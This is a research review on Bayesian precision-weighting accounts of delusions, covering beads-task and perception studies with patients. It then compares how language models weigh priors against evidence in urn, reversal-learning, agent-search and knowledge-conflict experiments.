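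Delusions may also persist for reasons unrelated to precision. Lincoln and colleagues found 74 published accounts that address why delusions last, only two of which were mainly about that question. According to many of these accounts, finding an explanation brings relief, which rewards the belief. According to others, people avoid whatever might disprove the belief. For example, someone who stays indoors to escape persecutors never finds out that the street is safe. Avoidance can't fully explain persistence, because some people with delusions don't withdraw and some delusions, such as grandiose ones, need not involve fear. Lincoln and colleagues conclude that no single account is sufficient.

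### One fault or two?

The *two-factor theory* of Max Coltheart and others attributes the persistence of a delusion to a separate cause. The first factor is an impairment that produces an odd experience and suggests what the delusion is about. The second, which lets the delusion persist, is a failure to evaluate the resulting belief and reject it.

Capgras delusion, the belief that impostors have replaced one's relatives, is the standard example. Familiar faces normally cause a small bodily response, such as a change in sweating, and people with the delusion lack it. But some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes also lack this response and don't have the delusion. The missing response therefore can't be sufficient, and there must be a second factor. Coltheart and colleagues attribute it to damage in the right frontal lobe that stops a person from using new evidence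 to revise the belief.

Precision theorists can explain the difference between these patients without a second factor. Parrott, drawing on the philosopher Andy Clark, suggests that people with Capgras delusion overestimate the precision of the error that the missing response creates, while the other patients have the same error but give it less weight. This is possible, but researchers would need to measure the weight separately to test it.

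Sterzer and colleagues argue that weak priors could produce both factors, by distorting perception and by making far-fetched explanations easier to accept. They also acknowledge evidence that weakened priors and amplified senses may be separate faults, which brings the two theories closer together.

Lincoln and colleagues raise objections to both the precision weighting account and the two-factor theory. People with Capgras delusion sometimes realise for a moment that the belief is false, and then return to it. If a strong high-level belief were shaping their perception, as the precision weighting account proposes, a change in the belief should change the perception too. Against the two-factor theory, they point out that healthy people also cling to beliefs despite the evidence, so a lasting failure to revise a belief may not require brain damage or any other marked deficit.

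### Why this belief?

Parrott's main objection concerns how the delusion starts. A large prediction error may explain why a man stops believing that the woman in front of him is his wife, but not why he decides that she is an impostor. He could instead think that she has changed her appearance or that he has a brain injury, or he could reach no conclusion. Similarly, if someone who always spends their holidays in Spain goes to Greece and says that Spain has become too expensive, that explains why they didn't go to Spain, but not why they chose Greece over Italy or over staying at home.

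Bayes' rule shows the gap. Suppose the man initially gives a brain injury a probability of one in a thousand and an impostor one in a million. If both would account equally well for the missing feeling, the evidence multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. The injury remains a thousand times more likely than the impostor, however precise the error. To reach the delusion, he must either start with unusual priors or think an impostor explains the feeling far better than an injury would. Theorists can put either assumption into a model, but then much of the explanation comes from that assumption rather than from precision.

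A person has to think of an explanation before they can judge it. No one can consider every possible explanation, and most people would never think of an impostor. Parrott suggests three ways the idea might become a candidate. A filter that normally removes absurd ideas could fail. A person could think of too few ordinary explanations and run out of them. Or a very large error could rule out all the existing candidates, so that the next idea to come to mind would be accepted because it had no competitors. But all three assume that the person has already thought of the impostor, so none explains where the thought came from.

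Parrott does not reject the framework, and counts its flexibility as a strength. Some people whose left side is paralysed insist that they can move their left arm, and Parrott suggests that their brains produce no error signal at all. Other theorists propose that some delusions develop because the brain expects too much noise and ignores its error signals, the reverse of the fault usually proposed. Harding and colleagues are more worried by this flexibility, and warn about a framework "that seems able to accommodate all possibilities". Their worry is reasonable, because if error signals that are too strong, too weak or missing can all lead to delusions, a researcher cannot tell from a diagnosis of delusion which one to expect.

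Williams and Montagnese, in *Bayesian Psychiatry and the Social Focus of Delusions*, ask why delusions focus on certain subjects. Almost all concern the person's place among other people, and the most common is the belief that someone intends to harm them. A general fault in weighing evidence should instead produce false beliefs about any subject.

One reply is that other people's intentions are especially hard to read, so social beliefs would be the first to go wrong. Williams and Montagnese answer that this predicts confusion about other people but doesn't explain why the mistakes so often involve malice towards the believer. Saying that others come to seem unreliable isn't enough either, since most people who consider astrologers unreliable don't suspect them of a plot.

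Their own proposal combines precision weighting with an evolutionary account. Missing a real enemy could be fatal for our ancestors, while suspecting a harmless person usually did less harm. Natural selection may therefore have left people with a bias towards detecting threats, and early abuse or exploitation could strengthen it. Enemies also hide their intentions, so a lack of evidence is not very reassuring. A general tendency to overrate weak signals would do most damage in a threat-detection system that already produces false alarms. This tendency would help to explain why a person becomes deluded, and the threat-detection system would explain why the delusion is about persecution.

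Williams and Montagnese describe the evolutionary part as highly schematic and note that it fits persecutory delusions better than other kinds. But it does answer an awkward question for the canonical account: why a very similar theory of autism, also based on over-precise sensory evidence, does not predict delusions of persecution. If they are right, two people could have the same error in precision, and only the one with a more sensitive threat system would come to believe that others were plotting against them.

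## Do people with delusions weigh evidence as the theory predicts?

To test whether someone weighs evidence correctly, a researcher needs to know how strong the evidence is. Psychologists have mostly used coloured beads, because they can calculate how much each bead should change a person's mind.

### The beads task

In the classic version, a participant sees two jars. One holds 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and the other holds 85 blue and 15 red. The experimenter hides one of the jars and shows beads from it one at a time. The participant asks for as many beads as they like and then says which jar it is. (The order of the beads is actually fixed in advance, so everyone sees the same evidence.)

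"Jumping to conclusions" means deciding after seeing very few beads. Tan, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian model of the jumping-to-conclusions bias and its relationship to psychopathology*, set the limit at two beads, while *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis* counted only people who stopped after one. One red bead makes the mostly red jar 85 percent likely, and a second raises that to 97 percent, so stopping after one or two is not obviously a mistake, and it is sensible if nothing depends on the answer.

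Meta-analyses from 2015 and 2016, which Tan and colleagues cite, found more jumping to conclusions among people with delusions. This seems to fit the canonical account, in which weak priors give new evidence too much weight. But most patients don't jump to conclusions. In *The relationship between jumping to conclusions and social cognition in first-episode psychosis*, 30 percent of patients did so with 85:15 jars and 14 percent with 60:40 jars. Some large studies have not found the bias in psychosis, according to *Psychotic‐Like Reasoning Styles in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder?*. In the 2015 meta-analysis, the correlation between delusional ideas and the amount of evidence people gathered was only −0.10.

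People may stop early because they misunderstand the instructions or want to go home. It is hard to check whether this affected patients more than controls. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* notes that only three of the 35 studies in one meta-analysis clearly reported the test conditions.

### Beads with money at stake

Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019), in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, redesigned the task to remove these problems. They recruited 26 patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and 25 healthy volunteers. They excluded six people who misunderstood the task, which left 24 patients and 21 volunteers. Eleven of these patients were not taking antipsychotic medication.

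Participants started each round with $30. A bead cost 30 cents, a wrong guess cost $15, and they could draw up to eight beads. The mix in the jars ranged from 60:40 to 100:0. The prices and the mix determine when it is best to stop drawing. After two beads of the same colour in a 90:10 round, a guess has a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 18 cents, which is less than the price of a third bead. After one bead in a 60:40 round, a guess has an expected loss of $6, so it is better to keep drawing. The task lasted at least 30 minutes however fast people guessed, so they gained nothing by hurrying. Before each choice, they also estimated how likely it was that the beads came from one of the jars.

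Patients with more severe delusions drew more beads. In the harder 60:40 rounds, the correlation was 0.49, and these patients also guessed more accurately. The link in those rounds held after the researchers adjusted for hallucinations, medication, working memory and income, and it also appeared in the unmedicated patients alone. Patients as a group drew fewer beads than volunteers once the researchers adjusted for delusion severity, but differences in socioeconomic status could explain that. The older finding that patients decide hastily may therefore have had little to do with their delusions.

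To find out why the more deluded patients kept drawing, Baker and colleagues fitted ten versions of the log-odds formula to the stated probabilities. In the version that fitted best, each person had one prior weight, which applied again at every bead, and a separate evidence weight for each mix of beads. The prior weight rose with delusion severity, with a correlation of 0.46 (95 percent confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.73, in a sample of 24). The evidence weight in the 60:40 rounds fell with severity, but the correlation of −0.30 was not statistically significant. The experiment is decent evidence for an effect on the prior weight, but it can't rule out a smaller effect on the evidence weight.

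In this experiment, the prior weight measures only how much the early beads in a round still count after later ones arrive. Neither patients nor volunteers clearly favoured a jar before the first bead, and the experiment did not test beliefs that people had held for years.

A person with a low prior weight favours the most recent evidence, so a higher prior weight can make someone more or less sure of the right answer, depending on the order of the beads. Baker and colleagues accept that the same bias might lead people to draw fewer beads if the sequences were different.

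It is also unclear whether the more deluded patients had a prior weight that was too high. Participants generally gave the latest bead more influence than earlier ones, which suggests that their prior weights were below one. The more deluded patients did this less, so they may have been closer to Bayes' rule in this respect than the other patients, even though they bought more beads than an ideal observer would.

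### Slow, noisy or closer to Bayes?

Tan and colleagues gave 12 versions of the beads task to 50 people from the general population, then repeated the study with 51 others. In both samples, people with more delusional ideas, such as a belief in telepathy, generally became sure of the correct jar more slowly. This partly agrees with the patient study. However, the number of beads participants drew did not depend on their delusional ideas, and in the first sample the slowing seemed to reverse with 55:45 jars, whereas in the patient study the effect was strongest when the jars were most alike.

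The two models also attribute slow updating to different causes. Tan's model has no weight for the prior, only for the evidence, so a person who kept relying on early beads would appear to be underweighting the later ones. The effect was small in any case, since by the model's estimate a person's delusional ideation would have to be at least eight standard deviations above average before altered evidence weights made them jump to conclusions.

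In other work, patients come closer to Bayes' rule than healthy people. *Probabilistic reasoning in schizophrenia is volatile but not biased* (Pfuhl and Tjelmeland, 2019) reanalysed three datasets with a total of 128 patients and 176 controls. Its model estimates how many of the most recent beads a person uses, how much their answers vary at random, and a multiplier on their log-odds, which is one for an ideal observer. In one dataset, the average multiplier was 0.32 for controls and 0.45 for patients, so both groups were too cautious, but patients less so. After two beads of the same colour from an 85:15 jar, when the right answer is 97 percent, these multipliers give 75 percent for controls and 83 percent for patients.

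However, the patients in that dataset used about five of the ten beads on average, compared with more than eight for controls, and their answers varied more than twice as much. Even the better multiplier was not consistent across datasets. In another dataset, where the jars had equal and opposite mixes, it was 0.55 for patients and 0.81 for controls.

Ignoring early beads has much the same effect as a low prior weight, which seems to contradict the finding about delusion severity. Both findings could hold, because Pfuhl and Tjelmeland compared patients with healthy people, whereas Baker and colleagues found a correlation with delusion severity among patients. Schizophrenia often impairs memory and attention, which could make patients as a group lose track of early beads, even if those with severe delusions hold on to them more than other patients do.

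The circular inference experiment by Jardri and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because it linked more severe delusions to overcounting evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that patients in that experiment may already have had a strong expectation that kept them from taking in the briefly displayed cue meant to supply the prior. Fitting a model that treats the cue as their prior would then make it look as if they gave priors too little weight.

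### Illusions and induced hallucinations

Perception experiments test priors that people have little conscious control over. Most people see the hollow inside of a mask as a face that bulges towards them, because every real face they have seen bulges outwards. People with schizophrenia are less prone to this *hollow-mask illusion*. *Unmasking schizophrenia* (Hughes, 2009) describes a study that attributed their resistance to a disconnection between what the eyes see and what the brain perceives. In precision weighting terms, their prior for faces is too weak to override the visual input.

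*A review of abnormalities in the perception of visual illusions in schizophrenia* found resistance to illusions in most studies, but not all. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. One study of 40 patients found that those with disorganised symptoms, such as muddled thinking, were less susceptible to this illusion than the other patients. Another found no difference between 30 patients and 23 controls. If resistance is associated with disorganised symptoms, it is weak evidence about what causes delusions.

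Conditioned hallucinations point towards strong priors. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, recruited 30 people who heard voices every day and 29 who did not hear voices. Fifteen of the first group and 14 of the second had a psychotic illness. Participants listened for a tone when a checkerboard appeared. At first the tone usually accompanied the checkerboard, at a volume they could just detect. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the checkerboard appeared without the tone more and more often.

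Every group sometimes reported a tone that wasn't there. Voice-hearers did so more often and with more confidence, whether or not they were ill. The participants probably weren't just guessing, because brain regions that respond to the tone were more active during these false reports than when people correctly reported silence. In a fitted model, voice-hearers gave the prior more weight relative to the evidence. But this relative weight is a ratio, so weak evidence would raise it as much as a strong prior would, and the voice-hearers were also less sensitive to the tones.

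The relative weight was associated with hearing voices, not with psychosis in general. A separate result may be more relevant to delusions. Participants with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between the checkerboard and the tone had become less reliable. Powers and colleagues say this could reflect a strong prior that such links are fixed, or a weak prior about volatility.

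*Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* reports that other researchers have since found stronger conditioned hallucinations in people at high risk of psychosis. In *Empirically Integrating the Evidence for Different Predictive Coding Components* (2025), people more prone to the effect relied more on their internal model and less on their senses than less prone people did. What they expect is less certain. Some of the studies in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* suggest that people prone to hallucinations expect to hear speech in noise, rather than responding unusually strongly to expectations that an experimenter creates.

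Strong priors can also improve perception. In *Shift toward prior knowledge confers a perceptual advantage in early psychosis*, Teufel and colleagues (2015) tested unmedicated people who had early psychotic symptoms but did not yet qualify for a diagnosis. Participants tried to interpret ambiguous pictures with and without information about their contents. According to PsyPost's *How hallucinations emerge from trying to make sense of an ambiguous world*, the information improved the performance of people with early symptoms more than that of healthy controls. In a second study of 40 healthy people, those more prone to psychosis also benefited more. A general impairment would not produce this advantage, so the result is good evidence that these participants relied more on prior knowledge.

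### Imprecision on both sides

Most of these experiments measure only the weight of the prior relative to the evidence. In *Bayesian accounts of perceptual decisions in the nonclinical continuum of psychosis*, Goodwin, Kugel and colleagues (2023) tried to measure each separately. They asked members of the public to imagine someone throwing a coin into a pond and to guess where it had landed. The evidence was five splashes, either close together or spread out. The prior came from experience of the two throwers, one of whom was more accurate than the other. Participants made 300 guesses. In an earlier task, they had located only the centre of the splashes, which showed how noisy their perception was.

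In a first sample of 363 people and a second of 782, those who reported more psychotic-like experiences relied more on the splashes. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.08, so psychotic-like experiences accounted for only about 1 percent of the differences in how much people relied on the splashes. Goodwin and colleagues estimated that people with more of these experiences also had less precise priors in both samples and noisier perception of the splashes in the larger one. They suggest that people with more of these experiences see the world as less stable in general.

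The evidence for less precise priors is weaker than it looks, because the researchers calculated the prior's variance instead of measuring it directly. They multiplied each person's noise in the splashes-only task by a factor that depends on how much the person relied on the splashes in the main task. Anyone who did the splashes-only task carelessly would therefore seem to have a less precise prior. The estimates of both variances were also higher for people with poorer working memory. The simplest explanation may be that some people respond more erratically, which would also fit the scattered answers of patients in the beads task.

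The direction of the imbalance may also depend on the experiment. *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures* (2026) presents this dependence as its main finding. Similarly, in *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts* (2017), Davies, Teufel and Fletcher link unusual perceptions and unusual beliefs to greater reliance on different types of prior knowledge.

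### Can any result count against the theory?

Precision theorists have cited as support both resistance to illusions, which suggests weak priors, and conditioned hallucinations, which suggest strong ones. *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis* (Haarsma, Kok and Browning, 2022) argues that these theories are "insufficiently constrained" and can explain any phenomenon in more than one way. Either a weak prior or over-precise evidence would predict resistance to the hollow mask illusion, and either a strong prior or imprecise evidence would predict hearing tones that aren't there. Theorists can also choose the level of the hierarchy, which adds more combinations.

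This is a fair criticism of the broad claim that psychosis involves abnormal precision, because no experiment described here could have contradicted that claim. Experiments can contradict narrower claims. For example, if weak priors at every level caused delusions, the patients with the most severe delusions should have discounted early beads fastest, but the reverse happened.

Defenders reply that the compromise account, which combines weak low-level priors with strong high-level ones, makes separate predictions for each level and stage of illness. It predicts that people at risk of psychosis have weak perceptual priors and ordinary abstract ones, while patients with delusions have weak perceptual priors and strong abstract ones.

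*Influence of Prior Beliefs on Perception in Early Psychosis* is the most direct test. It compared 30 patients with first-episode psychosis, 29 people at risk and 32 controls. Everyone heard blends of the syllables "ba" and "da" and said which was dominant. In one task, the perceptual prior was a face on the screen mouthing one of the syllables. In the other, the cognitive prior was the written letters "BA" or "DA", which participants had learned usually came before the matching sound. The researchers adjusted each blend until the person could no longer tell which syllable was dominant, then measured how far the lips or letters had moved that point.

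Switching the lip movements from one syllable to the other moved the point by 0.28 in people at risk, 0.37 in controls and 0.44 in first-episode patients, on a scale where 1 is the full range from pure "da" to pure "ba". Only the difference between the two clinical groups was statistically significant. The letters had a much smaller effect, about 0.07 on average, but they influenced first-episode patients more than either of the other groups.

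Patients had strong cognitive priors, as the theory predicts. But it also predicts that they should have weak perceptual priors, and theirs were at least as strong as those of controls. The at-risk group had the predicted pattern, although there was only slight evidence that its perceptual priors were weaker than those of controls. Medication could have affected the comparison between patients and the at-risk group, since 17 of the first-episode patients took antipsychotics and only three people at risk did. The groups also consisted of different people, so researchers would have to follow the same people from the at-risk stage onwards to see whether priors change as people become ill.

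Few other studies have tested the difference between levels. The same paper describes two by Katharina Schmack and colleagues. In one, healthy people with more delusional ideas relied less on perceptual priors and more on cognitive ones, as the theory predicts. In the other, the researchers found evidence against the difference in patients with schizophrenia.

The evidence on stage of illness is also inconsistent. Participants with early symptoms in Teufel and colleagues' study already relied heavily on prior knowledge, though they had not reached the threshold for a diagnosis. Knowledge of a picture's contents could be called a high-level prior, but the at-risk group in the syllable experiment used the written letters no more than controls did. *Increased face perception in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* (2026) reports that people at high risk see more faces in black-and-white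 images that only partly resemble faces, which a weak perceptual prior would not predict. They may expect faces more strongly, or they may be readier to say they see one.

Brain imaging might distinguish explanations that behaviour alone cannot. In the cortex, predictions from higher areas arrive mainly in the deep and superficial layers, whereas sensory signals arrive in the middle ones. Scanners can now measure these layers separately, and Haarsma and colleagues propose using them to find out which signal has changed. Goodwin and colleagues cite an early result that favours a sensory explanation. In healthy people, confident false perceptions were associated with activity in the middle layers of the visual cortex, whereas the strong-prior account would place the cause in signals from higher areas.

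## How do language models perform on the tasks given to patients?

Researchers can give a language model the beads task, or a close variant, by describing the jars in text. Boredom, which is a concern in the patient studies, doesn't affect a model even over thousands of rounds.

### Urns with a stated prior

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments, including an urn task. In this task, a wheel of fortune determines which of two urns a ball comes from. The model is told how the wheel is divided, what mix of colours each urn holds and what colour the ball is, then estimates the probability that the ball came from a particular urn. By varying the wheel and the urns, the researchers could fit separate weights for the prior and the evidence.

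The seven models examined most closely, including GPT-4 and Claude 1, all put much more weight on the prior than on the ball. People usually give both less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The published comparison scales each weight so that the average person scores one. A score above one on the prior therefore means that a model relied on it more than the average person does, but not necessarily more than Bayes' rule requires.

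An early version of ChatGPT made the opposite mistake in a similar task. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reran experiments in which a random draw selects one of two bingo cages and the player sees a sample of balls from it. Suppose the draw picks cage A three times out of four, and the sample favours cage B by 2 to 1. The odds are then 3 to 2 in favour of A, so a player who chooses A wins 60 percent of the time. A player who ignores the prior chooses B and wins 40 percent of the time. Mu and colleagues scored players by dividing their expected winnings by an ideal observer's, so the player who chooses B in this example scores 67 percent.

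Across the experiments, GPT-3.5 scored 75 percent because it ignored the prior. GPT-4 scored 93 percent and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 99 percent, compared with 96 percent for people. GPT-4 generally used Bayes' rule but made algebraic slips, and GPT-4o made far fewer. People scored well although only half of them followed Bayes' rule even approximately, because the scores depend on choices, and someone with a distorted belief will often still choose the right cage.

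Both studies tested GPT-4. It relied on the prior in CogBench, but in the other study it applied Bayes' rule with some arithmetic errors. The most likely reason for the difference is that the ChatGPT models explained their reasoning step by step, while CogBench normally had models complete the prompt with an answer. When Coda-Forno and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models' probabilistic reasoning improved. If this explanation is right, a fitted prior weight partly reflects how the researcher asked the question.

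In both tasks, the prior is also a number in the prompt. Nothing in a model's training favours cage A, so a model that overweights this prior is favouring one part of its context over another rather than relying on its parametric knowledge.

### Gathering evidence and interpreting it

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) let players choose what evidence they see, unlike in those experiments. The game has four buttons. One shows red 90 percent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then names the biased one, and only this final answer scores points. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round, so a player cannot always press the one they want.

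A red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 1.8, and a green divides them by five, so one green outweighs two reds. With these settings, the best strategy is to press whichever available button seems most likely to be the biased one. An ideal observer who does this wins 67.8 percent of games on average, ranging from 42 percent of games with two rounds to 83 percent of games with 15.

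Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall into a sampling loss and an inference loss. To measure the sampling loss, they kept the player's button presses but had an ideal observer give the final answer, then calculated how far success fell below 67.8 percent. The inference loss is the further drop when the player gives the final answer.

The 46 people who finished the experiment won about 61 percent of their games, about as many as the best models. They lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference. Models were better at inference and worse at sampling when they used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. The eight models tested this way lost an average of 5.1 points through sampling and 2.9 through inference. The table gives the losses for four of them, in percentage points.

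| Model | Sampling loss, low effort | Sampling loss, extended reasoning | Inference loss, low effort | Inference loss, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.9 | 4.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4 | 4.6 | 22.8 | 2.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Across the eight models, extended reasoning reduced the inference loss by 10.9 points and the sampling loss by 3.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning was the only model whose sampling was not significantly worse than people's. More effort on sampling might not close the gap, because gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, already wrote more when choosing buttons than when giving its final answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may sample better.

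Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a memory parameter, which is closely related to the prior weight that Baker and colleagues estimated in patients. In a forgetful player, the accumulated log-odds shrink by the same factor every round, which amounts to a prior weight below one. In a stubborn player, each observation counts for less than the one before, so early evidence dominates, as it would with a prior weight above one. The best human and model players had nearly perfect memory. Some weak models were stubborn and others were forgetful, and extended reasoning usually moved models towards perfect memory.

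In one game, the evidence swung from button C to button A around round 11. With high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence, and by round 14 its internal activity had moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A. With low effort, both its fitted memory and its internal activity stayed with C. This is only one game, but it illustrates how a model's stubbornness can depend on how much it reasons.

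How decisively a model's final answer followed the accumulated evidence explained 63 percent of the differences in inference loss, so memory was not the main reason that models drew bad conclusions. This measure can't separate indecision from giving the evidence too little weight. All four buttons start out equally likely, so a model that halves the weight of every observation makes the same final choices as one that weighs them correctly and then answers less decisively. Baker and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking participants for probabilities.

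### Do models stop too early?

The button game can't show whether a model jumps to conclusions, because the experimenters fix the number of rounds. Agents, which are language models that use tools such as search over many steps, provide better evidence because they can stop and answer after any step.

Some language models stop gathering evidence too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of attempts. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, also failed mainly by answering too soon.

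Small Qwen models could also err in the other direction. When the researchers told the models how many tool calls they could make and then doubled that limit, the models made 61 to 71 percent more calls but did no better. The agents judged the evidence correctly but rarely acted on those judgements when deciding whether to stop. When the surrounding software used the same judgements to make that decision, success rates rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5.

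The number of searches a model runs is a limited measure of how it weighs evidence, as was the number of beads that patients drew. A model may stop early because it overrates what it has found, or because its decision to stop doesn't depend on its assessment of the evidence. Correcting how it weighs evidence would help only in the first case.

### When the better choice changes

Reversal-learning tasks measure how quickly someone abandons a choice that used to be rewarded. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 choose between two planets, E and V, 250 times. Each choice won or lost 100 coins. At any point, either one planet won 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, or both won half the time. The prompt stated that the better planet could change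 but gave no probabilities. Before each choice, the model received its full history, and it had to answer with one letter and no explanation.

After a win, all three models almost always made the same choice again. After a loss, people switched about half the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 21 to 24 percent of the time, and DeepSeek only 4 percent.

Staying after a loss is often correct. Suppose a player knows that they will win 80 percent of the time on one planet and 20 percent on the other, and is 90 percent sure of being on the better one. Ignoring the chance that the better planet has changed, one loss should reduce that confidence to 69 percent and a second to 36 percent, so the player should stay after one loss and switch after two. By this standard, people may have switched too readily.

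DeepSeek's behaviour is much harder to justify. After the better planet changed, people chose the old one about three times on average, and Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose it 7 to 11 times. DeepSeek chose it 20 times when the states followed a fixed order and 27 times when the order was random. No state lasted longer than 16 trials, so DeepSeek often kept choosing the same planet through an entire state and into the next.

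The two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so a player who chose by tossing a coin would win about 125 of the 250 trials. DeepSeek won 84 with the fixed order and 118 with the random one. GPT-5.2 won 120 and 131, Gemini won 126 and 136, and people won 137. Persistence is especially harmful in this game because the state changes once seven of a player's last ten choices have been the better planet. None of these scores is far above chance, though Wang and colleagues conclude that rigid behaviour can coexist with high rewards.

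All three models also stuck with the old planet for longer when the order was random. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to unpredictability by committing more firmly, although volatility should raise the learning rate. Their measure may exaggerate this effect. It counts how long a player keeps choosing the planet that was better before the change, ignoring any period when both were equal. With a random order, but not with the fixed one, the same planet can be better before and after such a period. Staying with it is then correct, but the published definition still counts it as persistence.

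Other results suggest that models are more flexible. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player must work out a hidden rule for matching cards, and the rule changes without warning. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model except DeepSeek beat the human participants, though most of those models' errors came from persisting with an old rule. The standard card task gives accurate feedback, so one "wrong" after a run of correct answers is strong evidence that the rule has changed, whereas a loss on planet E could be bad luck. Models may therefore cope well with conclusive evidence but struggle when they have to accumulate it.

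Extended reasoning might help with that, as it did in the button game, but an older test gives some reason for doubt. On the easier version of the reversal task in *Reflection-Bench* (2024), DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 61, below the 68 needed to be clearly better than chance. GPT-4o mini, a small model without built-in extended reasoning, scored 74.

### Wins count for more than losses

Precision weighting does not easily explain why DeepSeek responded to wins and hardly at all to losses, because precision multiplies a prediction error whether the surprise is pleasant or unpleasant. When Wang and colleagues fitted separate learning rates, DeepSeek's rate was at most 0.03 for losses and between 0.14 and 0.52 for wins, depending on the schedule and the version of the fit.

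The cause of Gemini's persistence is less clear. In the simpler fit, it learned equally from wins and losses, at rates of about 0.25, and persisted because it consistently chose the planet it valued more. In a fit where each outcome also changed the value of the other planet, it learned from losses at less than half the rate it learned from wins. Wang and colleagues warn against treating such parameters as literal psychological quantities.

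*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 1.2 on choices between slot machines whose odds never changed. The model learned much more from outcomes that were better than expected (learning rate 0.86) than from those that were worse (0.08). When the prompt also revealed what the other machine would have paid, the asymmetry reversed for that machine, and the model learned more from its worse-than-expected payouts. In both cases, the model gave more weight to outcomes that supported its choice. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt attributed the choices to someone else.

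People show similar patterns, and the bias may be useful. Schubert and colleagues trained small artificial agents only to earn rewards in tasks like these, and they developed the same asymmetries. When the odds are stable, sticking with a good option through a run of bad luck usually earns more reward than switching. In an earlier study from Wang's group, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models under the strictest output settings rarely switched after a loss and still chose the better of two options at least 95 percent of the time.

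### From planets to stored facts

A model that does well on these tasks may still handle knowledge conflicts badly. An urn puzzle gives the model the prior and the strength of the evidence, and textbooks contain many worked examples. When a news article contradicts something the model learned in training, the model has to estimate how sure it should be of the old fact and how often the article's publisher is right. Gemini could quite possibly have solved a bead puzzle correctly even though it called Karpathy's articles fake. Likewise, a patient might judge the evidence from beads well and still refuse to reconsider a belief about their neighbours.

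Poor performance is more informative. DeepSeek had no stored knowledge of planets E and V, yet it still kept a preference it had formed during the game. A model can therefore resist evidence without a strong prior from training. The slot machine results suggest one reason, since Claude 1.2 favoured evidence for its choices only when the prompt presented those choices as its own. If the same is true of factual questions, a model may resist a correction partly because it gave the answer earlier, even if its training only weakly supports that answer.

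## How do models weigh their own knowledge against a document or hint?

Early experiments on conflicts between what a model learned in training and what it reads in a passage had mixed results. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) describes two of them. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the facts in a passage with similar but incorrect ones, and models strongly favored the answers from their training. In 2023, Xie and colleagues found that models could be highly susceptible to a passage or heavily biased towards what they had learned, depending on how the passage framed its claim.

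Framing also matters in newer tests. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models one-sentence false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same facts. Every model became more likely to give the false answer when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) replaced the single sentence.

Fouilhé and colleagues also found a problem with this kind of test. When given a false claim about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never named the true author. But many of them couldn't name the author without the false claim either, so they had no knowledge to weigh against it. Testing how a model weighs its prior therefore requires measuring the prior first.

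### Right answers and wrong documents

Wu and colleagues collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real page that contained the answer. They changed the answer on the page, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and compared each model's answers with and without the page. They also counted the cases where the page was right and the model's answer without it was wrong, because a model that ignored every document would score well on the altered pages alone.

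| Model | Followed a wrong page when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the page was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |

These models rarely kept a wrong answer when the retrieved text was right, but they often gave up a right answer when the text was wrong. They did so partly because the standard prompt told them to use the text. GPT-4 relied on it less often when prompted to use its own judgement than when prompted to follow the text strictly. Wu and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with errors, so their rates don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

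Models were slightly less likely to follow the page when they were more confident in their original answer. For each 10-point rise in the probability of that answer, the chance of following the page fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and the model. They also followed the page less often when its error was large. For example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 milligrams, when the correct figure was 30. It accepted a page that gave 45, but went back to 20 when the page gave 300.

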